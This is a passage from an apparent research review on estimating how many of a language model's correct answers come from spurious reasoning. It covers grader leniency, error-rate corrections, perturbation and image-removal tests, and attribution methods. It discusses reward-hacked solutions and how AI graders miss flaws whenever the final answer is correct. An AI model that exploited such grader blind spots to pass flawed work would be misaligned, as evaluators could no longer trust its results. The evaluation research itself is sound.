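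Even models trained specifically to grade reasoning steps can miss more flaws when the final answer is correct. These process reward models score each step of a solution, and developers use them to train other models or select among their solutions. One with 7 billion parameters caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but 67.8% of those with correct ones. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training labels are partly responsible. Developers often label a step automatically by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can correct a bad step and still reach the right answer, so the bad step can be labeled as good.

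Sun and colleagues then tested whether the correct answer itself causes the lenient verdicts. They used four models whose internals can be inspected, and took flawed solutions that each model had marked correct. They increased the final number by one in a copy of each solution and recorded the model's internal activity at that number. They then inserted this activity while the model read the original solution, a technique known as activation patching. The text still ended in the correct answer, but the model now represented it as the wrong one. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts flipped from correct to incorrect, depending on the model.

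The experiment is good evidence that the verdicts depended on the answer, but weaker evidence that the models would otherwise have found the flaw, because a grader should reject a solution with a wrong answer however good its reasoning. After the change, more of the models' written explanations included criticism of the reasoning. But that finding relies on another model's classifications, which matched people's only about three-quarters of the time.

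Models have similar trouble with flaws they introduced themselves. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write deliberately faulty explanations and later judge them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the judgments and the original instructions was 0.79 when the answer was wrong and 0.58 when it was right.

### Giving the grader the true answer

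Giving the grader a trusted answer might help by letting it concentrate on the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested this on 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from HLE. Three models wrote the solutions, and nobody planted any errors. 130 solutions had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but contained an error. So 24 of the 154 solutions with correct answers, or 15.6%, were flawed.

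Eight models graded every solution, first without seeing the true answer and then with it. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions. The graders' average balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity (the share of flawed solutions flagged) and specificity (the share of clean ones passed), rose from 64% to 80%. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from solutions with wrong answers, which graders flagged 30 percentage points more often. On the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, sensitivity fell from about 52% to 44%. The 95% interval for that change runs from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise, so seeing the true answer may have made graders worse at catching these flaws and is unlikely to have made them much better.

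A rule that flags every wrong answer without reading the reasoning would have a balanced accuracy of 89% on these solutions, better than the graders' average, but it would find none of the 24 correct answers with flawed reasoning. High accuracy on a mixed set of right and wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that a grader can estimate the spurious share.

In a second experiment, the researchers told seven of the graders that wrong answers were correct. The graders flagged solutions with those answers 66 points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. Graders had found the exact location of the first error without help in 177 cases, but after being given the false answer they passed the solution in 98 of them.

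Giving graders a false reference answer that contradicted a clean solution had a similar effect. They flagged the solution 58 percentage points more often, and 83% of the new flags were for a step in the middle of the argument. Real benchmarks can mislead graders in the same way. Of 99 HLE physics questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had reference answers that they judged incorrect or physically defective. Withholding the reference answer, as Ren and colleagues did with their panel, avoids this risk, though a grader can still work out the answer for itself.

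The 24 flawed solutions are an uncertain basis for a percentage. Physicists labelled about three-quarters of the full set, and two models labelled all of it through a structured debate. For solutions with both labels, the two agreed 79% of the time on whether there was an error. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and did so for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions.

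Of the 24 errors found in this study, 22 also did not affect the answer. Eight were in attempts that the model later repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips too small to change the result. Only the two solutions mentioned in the previous section, 1.3% of the correct answers, lacked a valid argument. One of these questions asked whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the *amplitude* falls. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

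The 1.3% and the hacked shares reported by Ren and colleagues measure different things. The physics study counted a plausible claim without a derivation as an error only if the claim was false, so a correctly guessed formula would pass.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

If a grader's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the estimate. Suppose a fraction t of the correct answers is truly spurious. The grader flags some of these, in proportion to its sensitivity, and also flags some of the sound ones, in proportion to 1 − specificity, its false-alarm rate. The observed share is the sum of the two:

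observed share = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives the standard correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction matters most when spurious answers are rare, because there are then many more sound answers to flag by mistake. In a follow-up study of students' written explanations, Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *The Correct Answer Trap*, tested Google's Gemma 4 on 2,282 correct answers, of which 61 (2.7%) came with flawed reasoning. The model flagged 83.6% of the flawed ones and 18.0% of the sound ones. That is about 51 real detections and 400 false alarms, so anyone who simply counted flags would put the share at 20%, seven times too high. The formula brings it back:

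(0.198 − 0.180) / (0.836 − 0.180) ≈ 0.027

The same calculation casts doubt on some of the hacked shares in the previous section. In the sample that specialists labelled, the panel used by Ren and colleagues caught 63 of 103 hacks, a sensitivity of 61.2%. It wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions, a specificity of 83.2%. If these rates held everywhere, the published figures would change as follows:

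| Solutions | Observed hacked share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers by GPT-4.1 | 44.1% | 61% |
| All solutions in the labelled sample | 32.4% | 35% |
| Correct answers by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.8% | 27% |
| Correct answers by GPT-5.5 | 21.0% | 9% |
| Correct answers by Kimi-K3 | 11.0% | −13% |
| Correct answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.2% | −19% |

The corrected figure for the labelled sample necessarily matches what the specialists found, because the error rates come from those same solutions and the formula reverses the calculation that produced them.

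Ren and colleagues describe all their hack rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed more hacks (40) than it raised false alarms (32). That reasoning works for the labelled sample, where 35% of the solutions were hacks. If only 10 solutions in 100 were hacks, the panel would miss about 4 of them and wrongly flag about 15 of the other 90, and would therefore report about 21%. The two kinds of error cancel when

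t = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity)] = 0.168 / (0.388 + 0.168) ≈ 30%

With these error rates, the panel undercounts hacks when their true share of correct answers is above 30% and overcounts them when it is below. For nine of the eleven models, the panel flagged less than 25% of correct answers as hacks, so the error rates alone do not support the claim that every rate is a lower bound.

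### Error rates that do not carry over

The corrected shares for Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are negative, which is impossible, so the correction must also be flawed. Part of the problem is the small labelled sample. With 190 clean solutions, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 12% to 23%, and across that range the corrected share for GPT-5.5 falls from 18% to below zero. But even a 12% false-alarm rate would give Kimi-K3 a negative share, because the panel flagged only 11.0% of its correct answers. The panel must therefore make fewer false alarms on some sets of solutions than on others.

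The easy problems support this. The panel flagged only 2.2% of their 603 solutions, so its false-alarm rate there cannot be much above 2.2%, compared with 17% in the labelled sample. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the panel does not over-flag. That is reasonable for easy problems, but solutions to hard problems give a grader more to misread. Ren and colleagues found that their first auditor, a single model used before the panel, had raised false alarms by mistaking honest errors for fabrications, standard approximations for a change of problem, and complete lists of cases for brute-force search.

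The panel's error rates may also differ between right and wrong answers, and Ren and colleagues do not report them separately. Honest errors are presumably more common behind wrong answers, so the panel may raise fewer false alarms on correct ones. It may also miss more hacks on correct answers, given what Sun and colleagues found. Either difference would raise the corrected share.

Flagged solutions were also oversampled. The first auditor had flagged 107 of the 300 solutions in the labelled sample (36%), but only about 22% of the same three models' ordinary solutions, averaged over the three subjects. The sample therefore contains too many clean solutions that look suspicious and too few hacks that look clean. If the panel tends to agree with the first auditor, the sample will overstate both the panel's false-alarm rate and its sensitivity.

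An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose the panel never flags a solution the first auditor passed. Reweighting the sample to match ordinary solutions would then give a false-alarm rate of about 10% and a sensitivity of about 45%. With those rates, GPT-5.5's observed 21% would be corrected to about 32%, instead of 9%. The real overlap between the panel and the first auditor is surely smaller, but the example shows that we can't tell from the published error rates alone whether the correction should raise or lower the estimate.

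Ren and colleagues avoid the sampling problem in a separate correction for the first auditor. Instead of sensitivity and specificity, they use the share of flagged solutions that specialists confirmed as hacks and the share of passed solutions that specialists nevertheless labelled as hacks. Oversampling flagged solutions does not distort either share. The corrected hack rate is

(confirmed share × fraction flagged) + (missed share × fraction passed)

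For the three models in the sample, this raises the rate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. It is better evidence that the true rates are higher, but it covers right and wrong answers together and concerns the first auditor, not the panel.

The corrected rate also depends heavily on the labels for solutions that the auditor passed. In chemistry, specialists labelled about 30% of those solutions as hacks. Because the auditor passed about four-fifths of all solutions, these hacks add about 23 percentage points to the corrected rate. Only one specialist labelled each solution, so nobody knows how many of these labels a second specialist would have disputed.

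### Looking only at correct answers

Even with perfect grading, the share of sound solutions would be higher among correct answers than among all answers, because sound reasoning makes a correct answer more likely. The spurious share is by definition a fraction of correct answers, so it is appropriate to estimate it from correct answers alone. However, the result does not measure how often the model reasons soundly in general.

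Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give an exact formula for the difference. As before, C stands for a correct answer and S for a sound route, each now counting as 1 if true and 0 if false:

P(S | C) − P(S) = [P(S and C) − P(S)P(C)] / P(C) = Cov(S, C) / P(C)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when soundness and correctness tend to occur together. Take the earlier example of a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, 60 of them soundly, and suppose that all 20 wrong answers came from unsound reasoning. The covariance is 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.15. The sound share is 75% among correct answers, 15 points higher than the 60% among all answers.

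Pan and Pan measured a gap of this kind in arithmetic problems made of linked steps. They changed an intermediate value and checked whether the model's new answer was right, rather than judging whether its reasoning was sound. GLM-5.3 gave the right new answer for 50.7% of 1,000 problems, but for 58.1% of the problems whose original version it had solved. That gap of 7.4 points has a 95% interval of 4.3 to 10.4. Three other models had gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 points, two of them too small to distinguish from zero.

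Some of GLM-5.3's gap arises because the problems it solved were easier. About 43% of the gap is associated with differences in the number of operations per problem, and the rest has no identified cause.

Selection can also create a false relationship between a cue and sound reasoning. Imagine 100 questions, half of which contain a cue that gives away the answer. The model reasons soundly on half of the questions with the cue and half of those without, so the cue has no effect on its reasoning. It answers correctly if it reasons soundly or has the cue:

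| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 25 correct | 25 correct |
| No cue | 25 correct | 25 wrong |

Among the correct answers, half of those given with the cue are sound, compared with all of those given without it. The cue's only effect was to correct 25 answers that would otherwise have been wrong, but an investigator who discarded the wrong answers might conclude that it made the model reason worse. Pan and Pan describe this mechanism but did not observe it. Their detector found no use of shortcuts when the prompts were neutrally worded, although it could not have recognised a model that used a correct cue without saying so.

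### What a good study should report

The simplest way to avoid most of these problems is to have people label a random sample of correct answers. If the true spurious share is 10%, accurate labels on 300 independent correct answers would give an estimate within about 3.4 percentage points of it in 95% of samples. Specialists labelled roughly 300 solutions for Ren and colleagues. Researchers can then use an automatic grader to cover more models or questions, if they measure its sensitivity and specificity on correct answers of similar difficulty. Labelling some wrong answers as well would reveal the selection effect.

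Two people should label each solution without seeing each other's labels, the automatic verdict or the name of the model. Their disagreements show how much the estimate depends on judgment. They should also record whether the answer depends on any flaw they find, since the estimate in the physics study is either 15.6% or 1.3% depending on that distinction.

Statistics that need no trusted labels are a poor substitute for error rates measured against such labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point lists. Zhu had built the answers so that their true labels were known. A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the true labels, even though 4.7% of the verdicts were wrong, because the measure mostly reflected the set of answers. The two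 error rates showed that the model was lenient, since it accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

Zhu recommends reporting both rates with intervals clustered by question. Solutions to the same question tend to share difficulties and grading errors, so they carry less information than solutions to different questions. With m solutions per question and a correlation of r between them, n solutions are worth about

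n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. The physics study had three solutions to each of 79 questions. If the correlation were 0.5, its 237 solutions would be worth about 118 independent ones, and an ordinary interval would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.4. The researchers allowed for this by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, keeping all three solutions together, and recalculating the result each time.

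## Changing the question and watching the answer

A written solution may not show how a model reached its answer, and graders can misread it. Counterfactual perturbation avoids both problems by comparing only the model's answers before and after a change to the question. Pfungst's blinders worked this way, hiding the questioner without changing the question, so a horse that could add should have done just as well with them on.

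### Three kinds of change

Take the word problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, leaving 9.

Some changes to the problem should not affect the answer, such as replacing the cafeteria with a bakery or mentioning that five of the apples are small. If the model no longer answers 9, it was probably relying on irrelevant wording, but if it still does, it may have either worked out the answer or memorized it for this problem.

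Other changes should alter the answer. If the cafeteria buys 10 apples, the answer becomes 13. If the output is still 9, the model probably recalled the old answer or ignored the new number. An output of 13 shows that the model's method works on at least two versions of the question. Any other answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have used the right method and miscalculated.

Investigators can also remove information that the answer depends on, such as the number of apples bought. The problem then can't be solved, so a model that outputs 9 must have guessed or recalled it. This proves that a spurious route was available, but not that the model used it on the complete problem.

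If the changed question is still solvable, the result can put a floor under the spurious share. Let L be the fraction of originally correct answers that turn wrong, and t the spurious share. Let e be the fraction of sound answers that also turn wrong, because the new version is harder or the model slips. Sound answers contribute (1 − t)e to the loss and spurious ones contribute at most t, so

L ≤ (1 − t)e + t, and therefore t ≥ (L − e) / (1 − e)

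If a model loses 30% of its correct answers when the question is changed, and sound answers would fail 10% of the time, then at least 22% of the original correct answers were spurious. This method gives no upper limit, because a spurious route may still produce the right answer after the change. When a study reports only the average accuracy before (a) and after (b), (a − b)/a can be used to estimate L, the share of correct answers lost. The estimate is never larger than L, because answers that change from wrong to right offset some of the losses.

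### From school arithmetic to graduate economics

In 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues made this method widely known with *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned school-level word problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed. Adding one irrelevant clause reduced it more, by up to 65%.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) edited hard competition problems. Some edits left the original method valid, while others made it fail. Models did worse on the second kind, sometimes because they used the original method anyway. A model can therefore memorise a method as well as an answer. But an edit that makes the original method fail may also make the problem harder for everyone.

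Akimitsu (*Wrong and More Confident*, 2026) ran a larger and more careful version of the irrelevant-clause test, using 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems that do not appear in any public source. Each problem had two versions, one with an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but changed neither the method nor the answer. Each of 38 models answered every version five times with a request to explain and five times without.

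When asked to explain, the models got 62.2% of the clean problems right and 49.1% of those with the red herring. Averaged over both ways of asking, the red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it, and the most affected lost 27.3 points. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

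Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 49.1%, a drop equal to 21% of the original correct answers. If the passage never misled a sound solver, at least 21% of those answers came from spurious routes. If it misled sound solvers 10% of the time, the minimum would be 12%. The experiment had no human comparison group, so the actual rate at which the passage misleads sound solvers is unknown.

A second result shows that a route can be fragile without being unsound. A judge model also marked whether each explanation matched the reference solution, and the share that matched fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, almost as much as accuracy did. Many of the answers that became wrong must therefore have had good written reasoning on the clean version, which a grader would have passed. The models could carry out the derivation but could not reliably tell which facts it needed.

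Whether to call those original answers spurious depends on which questions count as relevantly similar. Problems outside exams usually come with irrelevant details, so it seems reasonable to expect a sound route to lead to the correct answer despite a 37-word distraction. Someone who only wants to know whether the model understands monopoly pricing could reasonably disagree.

### When no listed option is right

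Researchers often replace the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A model that works out the diagnosis should select this new option, but one that picks whichever option looks familiar will choose a wrong answer.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. After a clinician checked the altered questions, the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers on the original versions of these questions to 57 on the altered ones, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The other three models each gave 18 to 25 fewer correct answers.

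These figures would put the spurious share at 10% or more for DeepSeek-R1 and 47% or more for Llama if the change never made sound solvers fail, but it probably sometimes does. Exam questions often ask for the best of the listed options, and once the best is gone, the second best may be defensible. That could be why about a third of the altered questions failed the clinician's check. A solver also has to reject every other option to choose the new one, instead of recognising a single good answer.

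Models may also be reluctant to choose an option like "None of the above". *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that they compare the options and pick the least bad. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) includes 18 cases in which the correct diagnosis was not on the list. When the researchers added "None of the above", OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose it in only 4 of them. The model could not have answered these cases correctly before the option was added, so its failures cannot be due to a spurious route to a correct answer.

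In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), language models' accuracy fell from about 63.2% to 28.5% when "None of the above" replaced the correct answer. The paper describes parallel patterns in humans, who seem to have similar trouble.

The most robust model, DeepSeek-R1, can serve as a yardstick for the extra difficulty. If its entire 10% loss was due to difficulty, and the altered questions were no harder for Llama when it reasoned soundly than for DeepSeek-R1, at least 42% of Llama's original answers would still have been spurious. The second assumption is doubtful, because a weaker model may be worse at rejecting four plausible options even when it has the medical knowledge.

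Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) found in *None of the Others* that accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5% of its original value, depending on the model, and that some models did worse than random guessing.

Newer models do better. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 100 licensing-exam questions. They answered 92–96% of the original questions correctly. When the correct option was removed, they chose a wrong one 6–18% of the time. Without adjusting for difficulty, this gives floors from 2% for Gemini to 11% for Claude. However, the prompt included a warning that the answer might not be listed, which made the test easier. On a second set, from Indian medical entrance exams, the models chose a wrong option 25–41% of the time.

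A harsher change is to withhold the options altogether. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) did this with twelve models on 2,576 medical questions, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Blind guessing would account for only 6 of the 31 points lost, because a model that could solve 76% of four-option questions and guessed at the rest would score about 82%.

The other 25 points could come from eliminating wrong options, which is often sound reasoning. A doctor who can rule out three of four diagnoses has good grounds for choosing the fourth, even if it would not have come to mind unprompted. The fall therefore suggests that multiple-choice scores overstate what models can produce unaided, but it does not establish a minimum for the spurious share.

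### Answering without the image

Many medical benchmarks pair a question with a scan or photograph. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical, but left out the images without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy, and they often described details of pictures they had never received.

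These percentages overstate the problem, because random guesses are sometimes right. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score about 20%, which is 33% of GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images.

Still, the questions clearly contain cues to the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

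The answer options are one source of such cues. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) collected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, when chance was 20%. The paper then replaced all the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, while its accuracy with the image rose to 90.9% because the new wrong options were easy to rule out. Its success without the image had therefore depended on the original wrong options, perhaps because it remembered them or because they hinted at the kind of disease.

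A model can score well without images and still use them when it has them. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions correctly without the images and about 641 with them. So anywhere from zero to 71% of its correct answers with images could have come from the routes it used without them.

Asadi and colleagues have a way of narrowing this down. They removed every question that GPT-5.1 or either of the two Gemini models had answered correctly without the image, then looked at accuracy with the image on the rest:

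| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 on all questions | GPT-5.1 on those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% | 15.4% |

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered nearly half the questions without the images, but it also did well on the questions that no model could answer without them. It can evidently use the images on those questions, and may well have used them on the others too. On MicroVQA, it did no better than chance once the questions that some model could answer without the images were removed, so the images seem to have helped it little. This filter also removes easy questions, which lowers accuracy even for a model that uses every image, but the MMMU-Pro result suggests that this effect need not be large.

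The risk that a model answers correctly without using the image depends on the benchmark. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that seeing the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points across ten domains. On the CT and MRI questions in *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), accuracy falls close to chance without the image.

One weakness of removal tests is that some models refuse to answer when something is missing. GPT-4o, for example, scored 3.4% on the 175 journal questions without images, mostly because it declined to answer. Refusing is good behaviour, but it prevents investigators from learning which cues the model would otherwise have used.

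The deleted information must also be necessary to answer the question. Afrasyab deleted the patient's case history from exam questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." The four models chose a different option on 10–20% of the licensing-exam questions, but on 86–92% of the Indian ones. The Indian questions are short, and many make sense without the deleted text, so the models were often right to answer.

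### Swapping the image

A stronger test replaces the image with one that changes the correct answer. The model still has the information it needs to answer without refusing or falling back on a default. Gu and colleagues did this for 40 questions, choosing a new image that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may be harder to read. Both models still chose the answer that matched the new image about half the time, which is far above chance.

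Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, added a control. They asked eight openly available systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a certain finding was present, then substituted another patient's X-ray with either the same correct answer or the opposite one. A system that reads X-rays well should change its answer only when the correct answer changes.

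| System | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the X-ray | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not the label did, so they did not depend on the finding being asked about. The other three language models left about half of their correct answers unchanged when the X-ray showed the opposite.

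The classifier's result is a reason for caution in concluding that about half of those models' correct answers were spurious. The classifier never reads the wording of a question, yet it kept 40.5% of its correct answers after the opposite-label swap. Much of the retention must therefore come from misreading the second X-ray, which does not show that the model ignored the first.

The same study shows how removing the image can mislead. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three language models that normally used the image answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. This preserved 25% to 41% of their correct answers. Defaulting to "no" without the X-ray does not show how the models had reached the same answers with it.

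Investigators can make similar swaps in text. In one test by Mancoridis and Hitzig, a model makes the smallest change to a multiple-choice question that leaves a neighbouring option as the only correct one. Someone has to check the rewrites, because a badly altered question would make a sound solver look unreliable.

### Ten grids for one rule

Researchers can also ask many questions that share a rule, rather than altering one question once. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles like those in ConceptARC. Their dataset, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 puzzles. Each has three worked examples and ten test grids that all follow the same rule but have different answers. A solver who knows the rule should get all ten right, apart from slips.

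The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the individual grids but solved all ten grids for only 23.2% of the puzzles. The researchers tested only open-weight models, so these figures do not cover the strongest closed models.

How many of the credited grids came from puzzles whose rule the model did not have? The following estimate is not from Mondorf and colleagues. Suppose the model has the rule for a fraction r of the puzzles and then fails on any one grid with probability e. On the other puzzles, it has a fixed chance q of getting each grid right, perhaps from a partly correct rule. Then

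r(1 − e) + (1 − r)q = 0.635

r(1 − e)^10 + (1 − r)q^10 = 0.232

For any assumed slip rate e, these equations give r and q. The share of credited grids that came from puzzles without the rule is (1 − r)q / 0.635:

| Slip rate | Puzzles with the rule | Success rate without it | Credited grids from puzzles without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 53% | 64% |
| 5% | 39% | 44% | 42% |
| 10% | 66% | 11% | 6% |

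The estimated share of correct answers that come from spurious routes depends almost entirely on the slip rate. A solver who fails on just 5% of grids will complete all ten only about 60% of the time. At a slip rate of about 10.6%, slips alone would explain both published figures, and the estimated share would be zero.

In the rule study by Beger and colleagues, o3 got about 4% of grids wrong after stating the intended rule. If Qwen made this kind of error equally often, about 47% of its credited grids would come from puzzles without the rule. But Claude Sonnet 4's rate for this error was about 23%, so the rate differs between models. In ConceptARC-100, a grid fails if a single cell is wrong or if the reply runs out of space.

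We cannot determine the share from the three published figures alone. The third figure is that Qwen solved at least one grid for 93.2% of the puzzles. If the model never slipped and had a 53% chance on each of a puzzle's ten grids, the equations predict more than 99%. A slip rate of 9.7% fits all three figures and gives a share of only 9%. The figures also fit if there are no slips but the model cannot solve any grid for about 7% of the puzzles, and the share is then 64% again.

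Neither version is quite realistic. Mondorf and colleagues found that the proportion of puzzles solved falls steadily as the required number of correct grids rises from one to ten. If there were only two or three types of puzzle, the curve should have flat stretches, so it is more likely that the model's rules range from useless to nearly right.

Qwen also answers each grid in a separate reply, so it has to infer the rule again each time. If it finds the right rule in eight replies and a wrong one in two, its eight correct answers may all be sound. But the calculation would either count the puzzle as one where Qwen lacked the rule or count the two failures as slips. So the 64% is better read as the share of credit from puzzles that Qwen hadn't reliably mastered than as the share that was spurious.

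The measure changes when the model gets better evidence about the rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network, VARC, on the puzzles' worked examples. With three examples per puzzle, it solved 17.6% of the grids, and it solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it solved 77.4% of the grids, and all ten for 58.3% of the puzzles. Assuming the network makes no mistakes on puzzles whose rule it has learned, the share of credit from puzzles whose rule it hasn't learned fell from 89% to 25%. We would expect this drop if the extra examples ruled out shortcuts that had fitted the first three.

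### Familiar questions

Models may do worse on new versions of a question because they saw the original in training. Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.7% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 63.5% on the new puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues judged the new puzzles to be no harder and suspect that some models had seen the old ones. But the two sets also differ in form. Qwen's accuracy on counting puzzles fell from 91.1% to 33.3%, perhaps because in the new ones the count is drawn over the input grid instead of on its own.

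A drop in accuracy can still reveal spurious answers when the model has seen the original questions before. If the model recalled an original answer, that answer was spurious and the test correctly detected it. But exposure can also help a model reason soundly, as practice helps a student. In that case, the drop shows that the original score overestimated performance on new questions. It doesn't show that the original answers came from unsound reasoning.

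Nananukul and Kejriwal tried to measure familiarity directly. They showed models only the answer options of medical questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The best models succeeded about a quarter of the time. All twelve models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points on average. If familiarity caused all of that advantage, it would add about 2 points to the overall score of a model that could reconstruct a quarter of the questions.

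Reconstruction is only a rough guide to whether a model has seen a question, because the model may infer the question from distinctive options or fail to reconstruct one it has seen. Still, most of each model's correct answers were to questions it could not reconstruct, so this kind of recall is unlikely to explain most of the accuracy on these exams.

### Bounds and warnings

A drop in accuracy gives a lower bound on the spurious share only if investigators know how often sound solvers would fail on the changed version. They could find out by giving both versions to experts who can solve the original, and by asking the model the original question several times to see how often it answers wrongly. None of the tests on text questions described here measured this rate, so their lower bounds depend on assumptions. A large drop is still a good reason to distrust the original score.

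The drop in accuracy, whatever its size, does not set an upper limit on the share of correct answers that come from shortcuts, because a shortcut can survive any change that leaves its cue in place. The network that told stars from moons by their position would have passed any test that altered only their colour. LLaVA-Med kept all of its correct answers when the new X-ray had the same label, which would have looked like perfect robustness. Only the swap to an X-ray with the opposite label showed that the model always answers "yes".

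## Tracing answers to parts of the input or the training data

Attribution scores every part of the input, or every training example, by how much it contributed to the answer. It might therefore point to a cue that nobody suspected, whereas a test that changes the question can only catch cues that the investigator thought to change.

### Right because of a watermark

Suppose a classifier looks for horses in photographs using two features. The first, x₁, measures how horse-like the shapes are, from 0 to 3. The second, x₂, is 1 if the picture has a certain watermark and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier computes

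f = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2

and answers "horse" if f is above zero.

| Picture | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Answer | Score without the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred horse, watermark | 1 | 1 | 2 | Horse (right) | −1 |
| Clear horse, watermark | 3 | 1 | 4 | Horse (right) | 1 |
| Clear horse, no watermark | 3 | 0 | 1 | Horse (right) | 1 |
| Car, watermark | 0 | 1 | 1 | Horse (wrong) | −2 |

The simplest attribution method computes the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each feature changes. Here the gradient is 1 for the shapes and 3 for the watermark in every picture, even the one without a watermark. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives the actual contributions, which for the blurred horse are 1 from the shapes and 3 from the watermark.

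In a neural network the gradient varies from one input to the next. The method of integrated gradients therefore averages it along a straight path from a blank input x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. If neuron j holds relevance Rⱼ, and zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to it, then neuron i receives

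Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where k runs over all the neurons that feed j. For the blurred horse, LRP splits the score of 2 in the ratio 1 to 3, giving 0.5 to the shapes and 1.5 to the watermark. In a real image every pixel gets a score, and the scores together form a heatmap.

For the clear horse with a watermark, the horse and the watermark each contribute 3. The watermark gets half the credit, although the answer would have been right without it. Attribution measures what contributed to an answer, which may include features that weren't necessary for it.

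Ordinary training can produce a classifier that relies partly on an artefact but still gives correct answers. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), Anders, Weber and colleagues trained a two-feature classifier on data in which some members of one class carried an artefact. The boundary between the classes tilted towards the artefact, but the classifier still got every example right, so the problem could not be detected from its accuracy.

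### From heatmaps to a count

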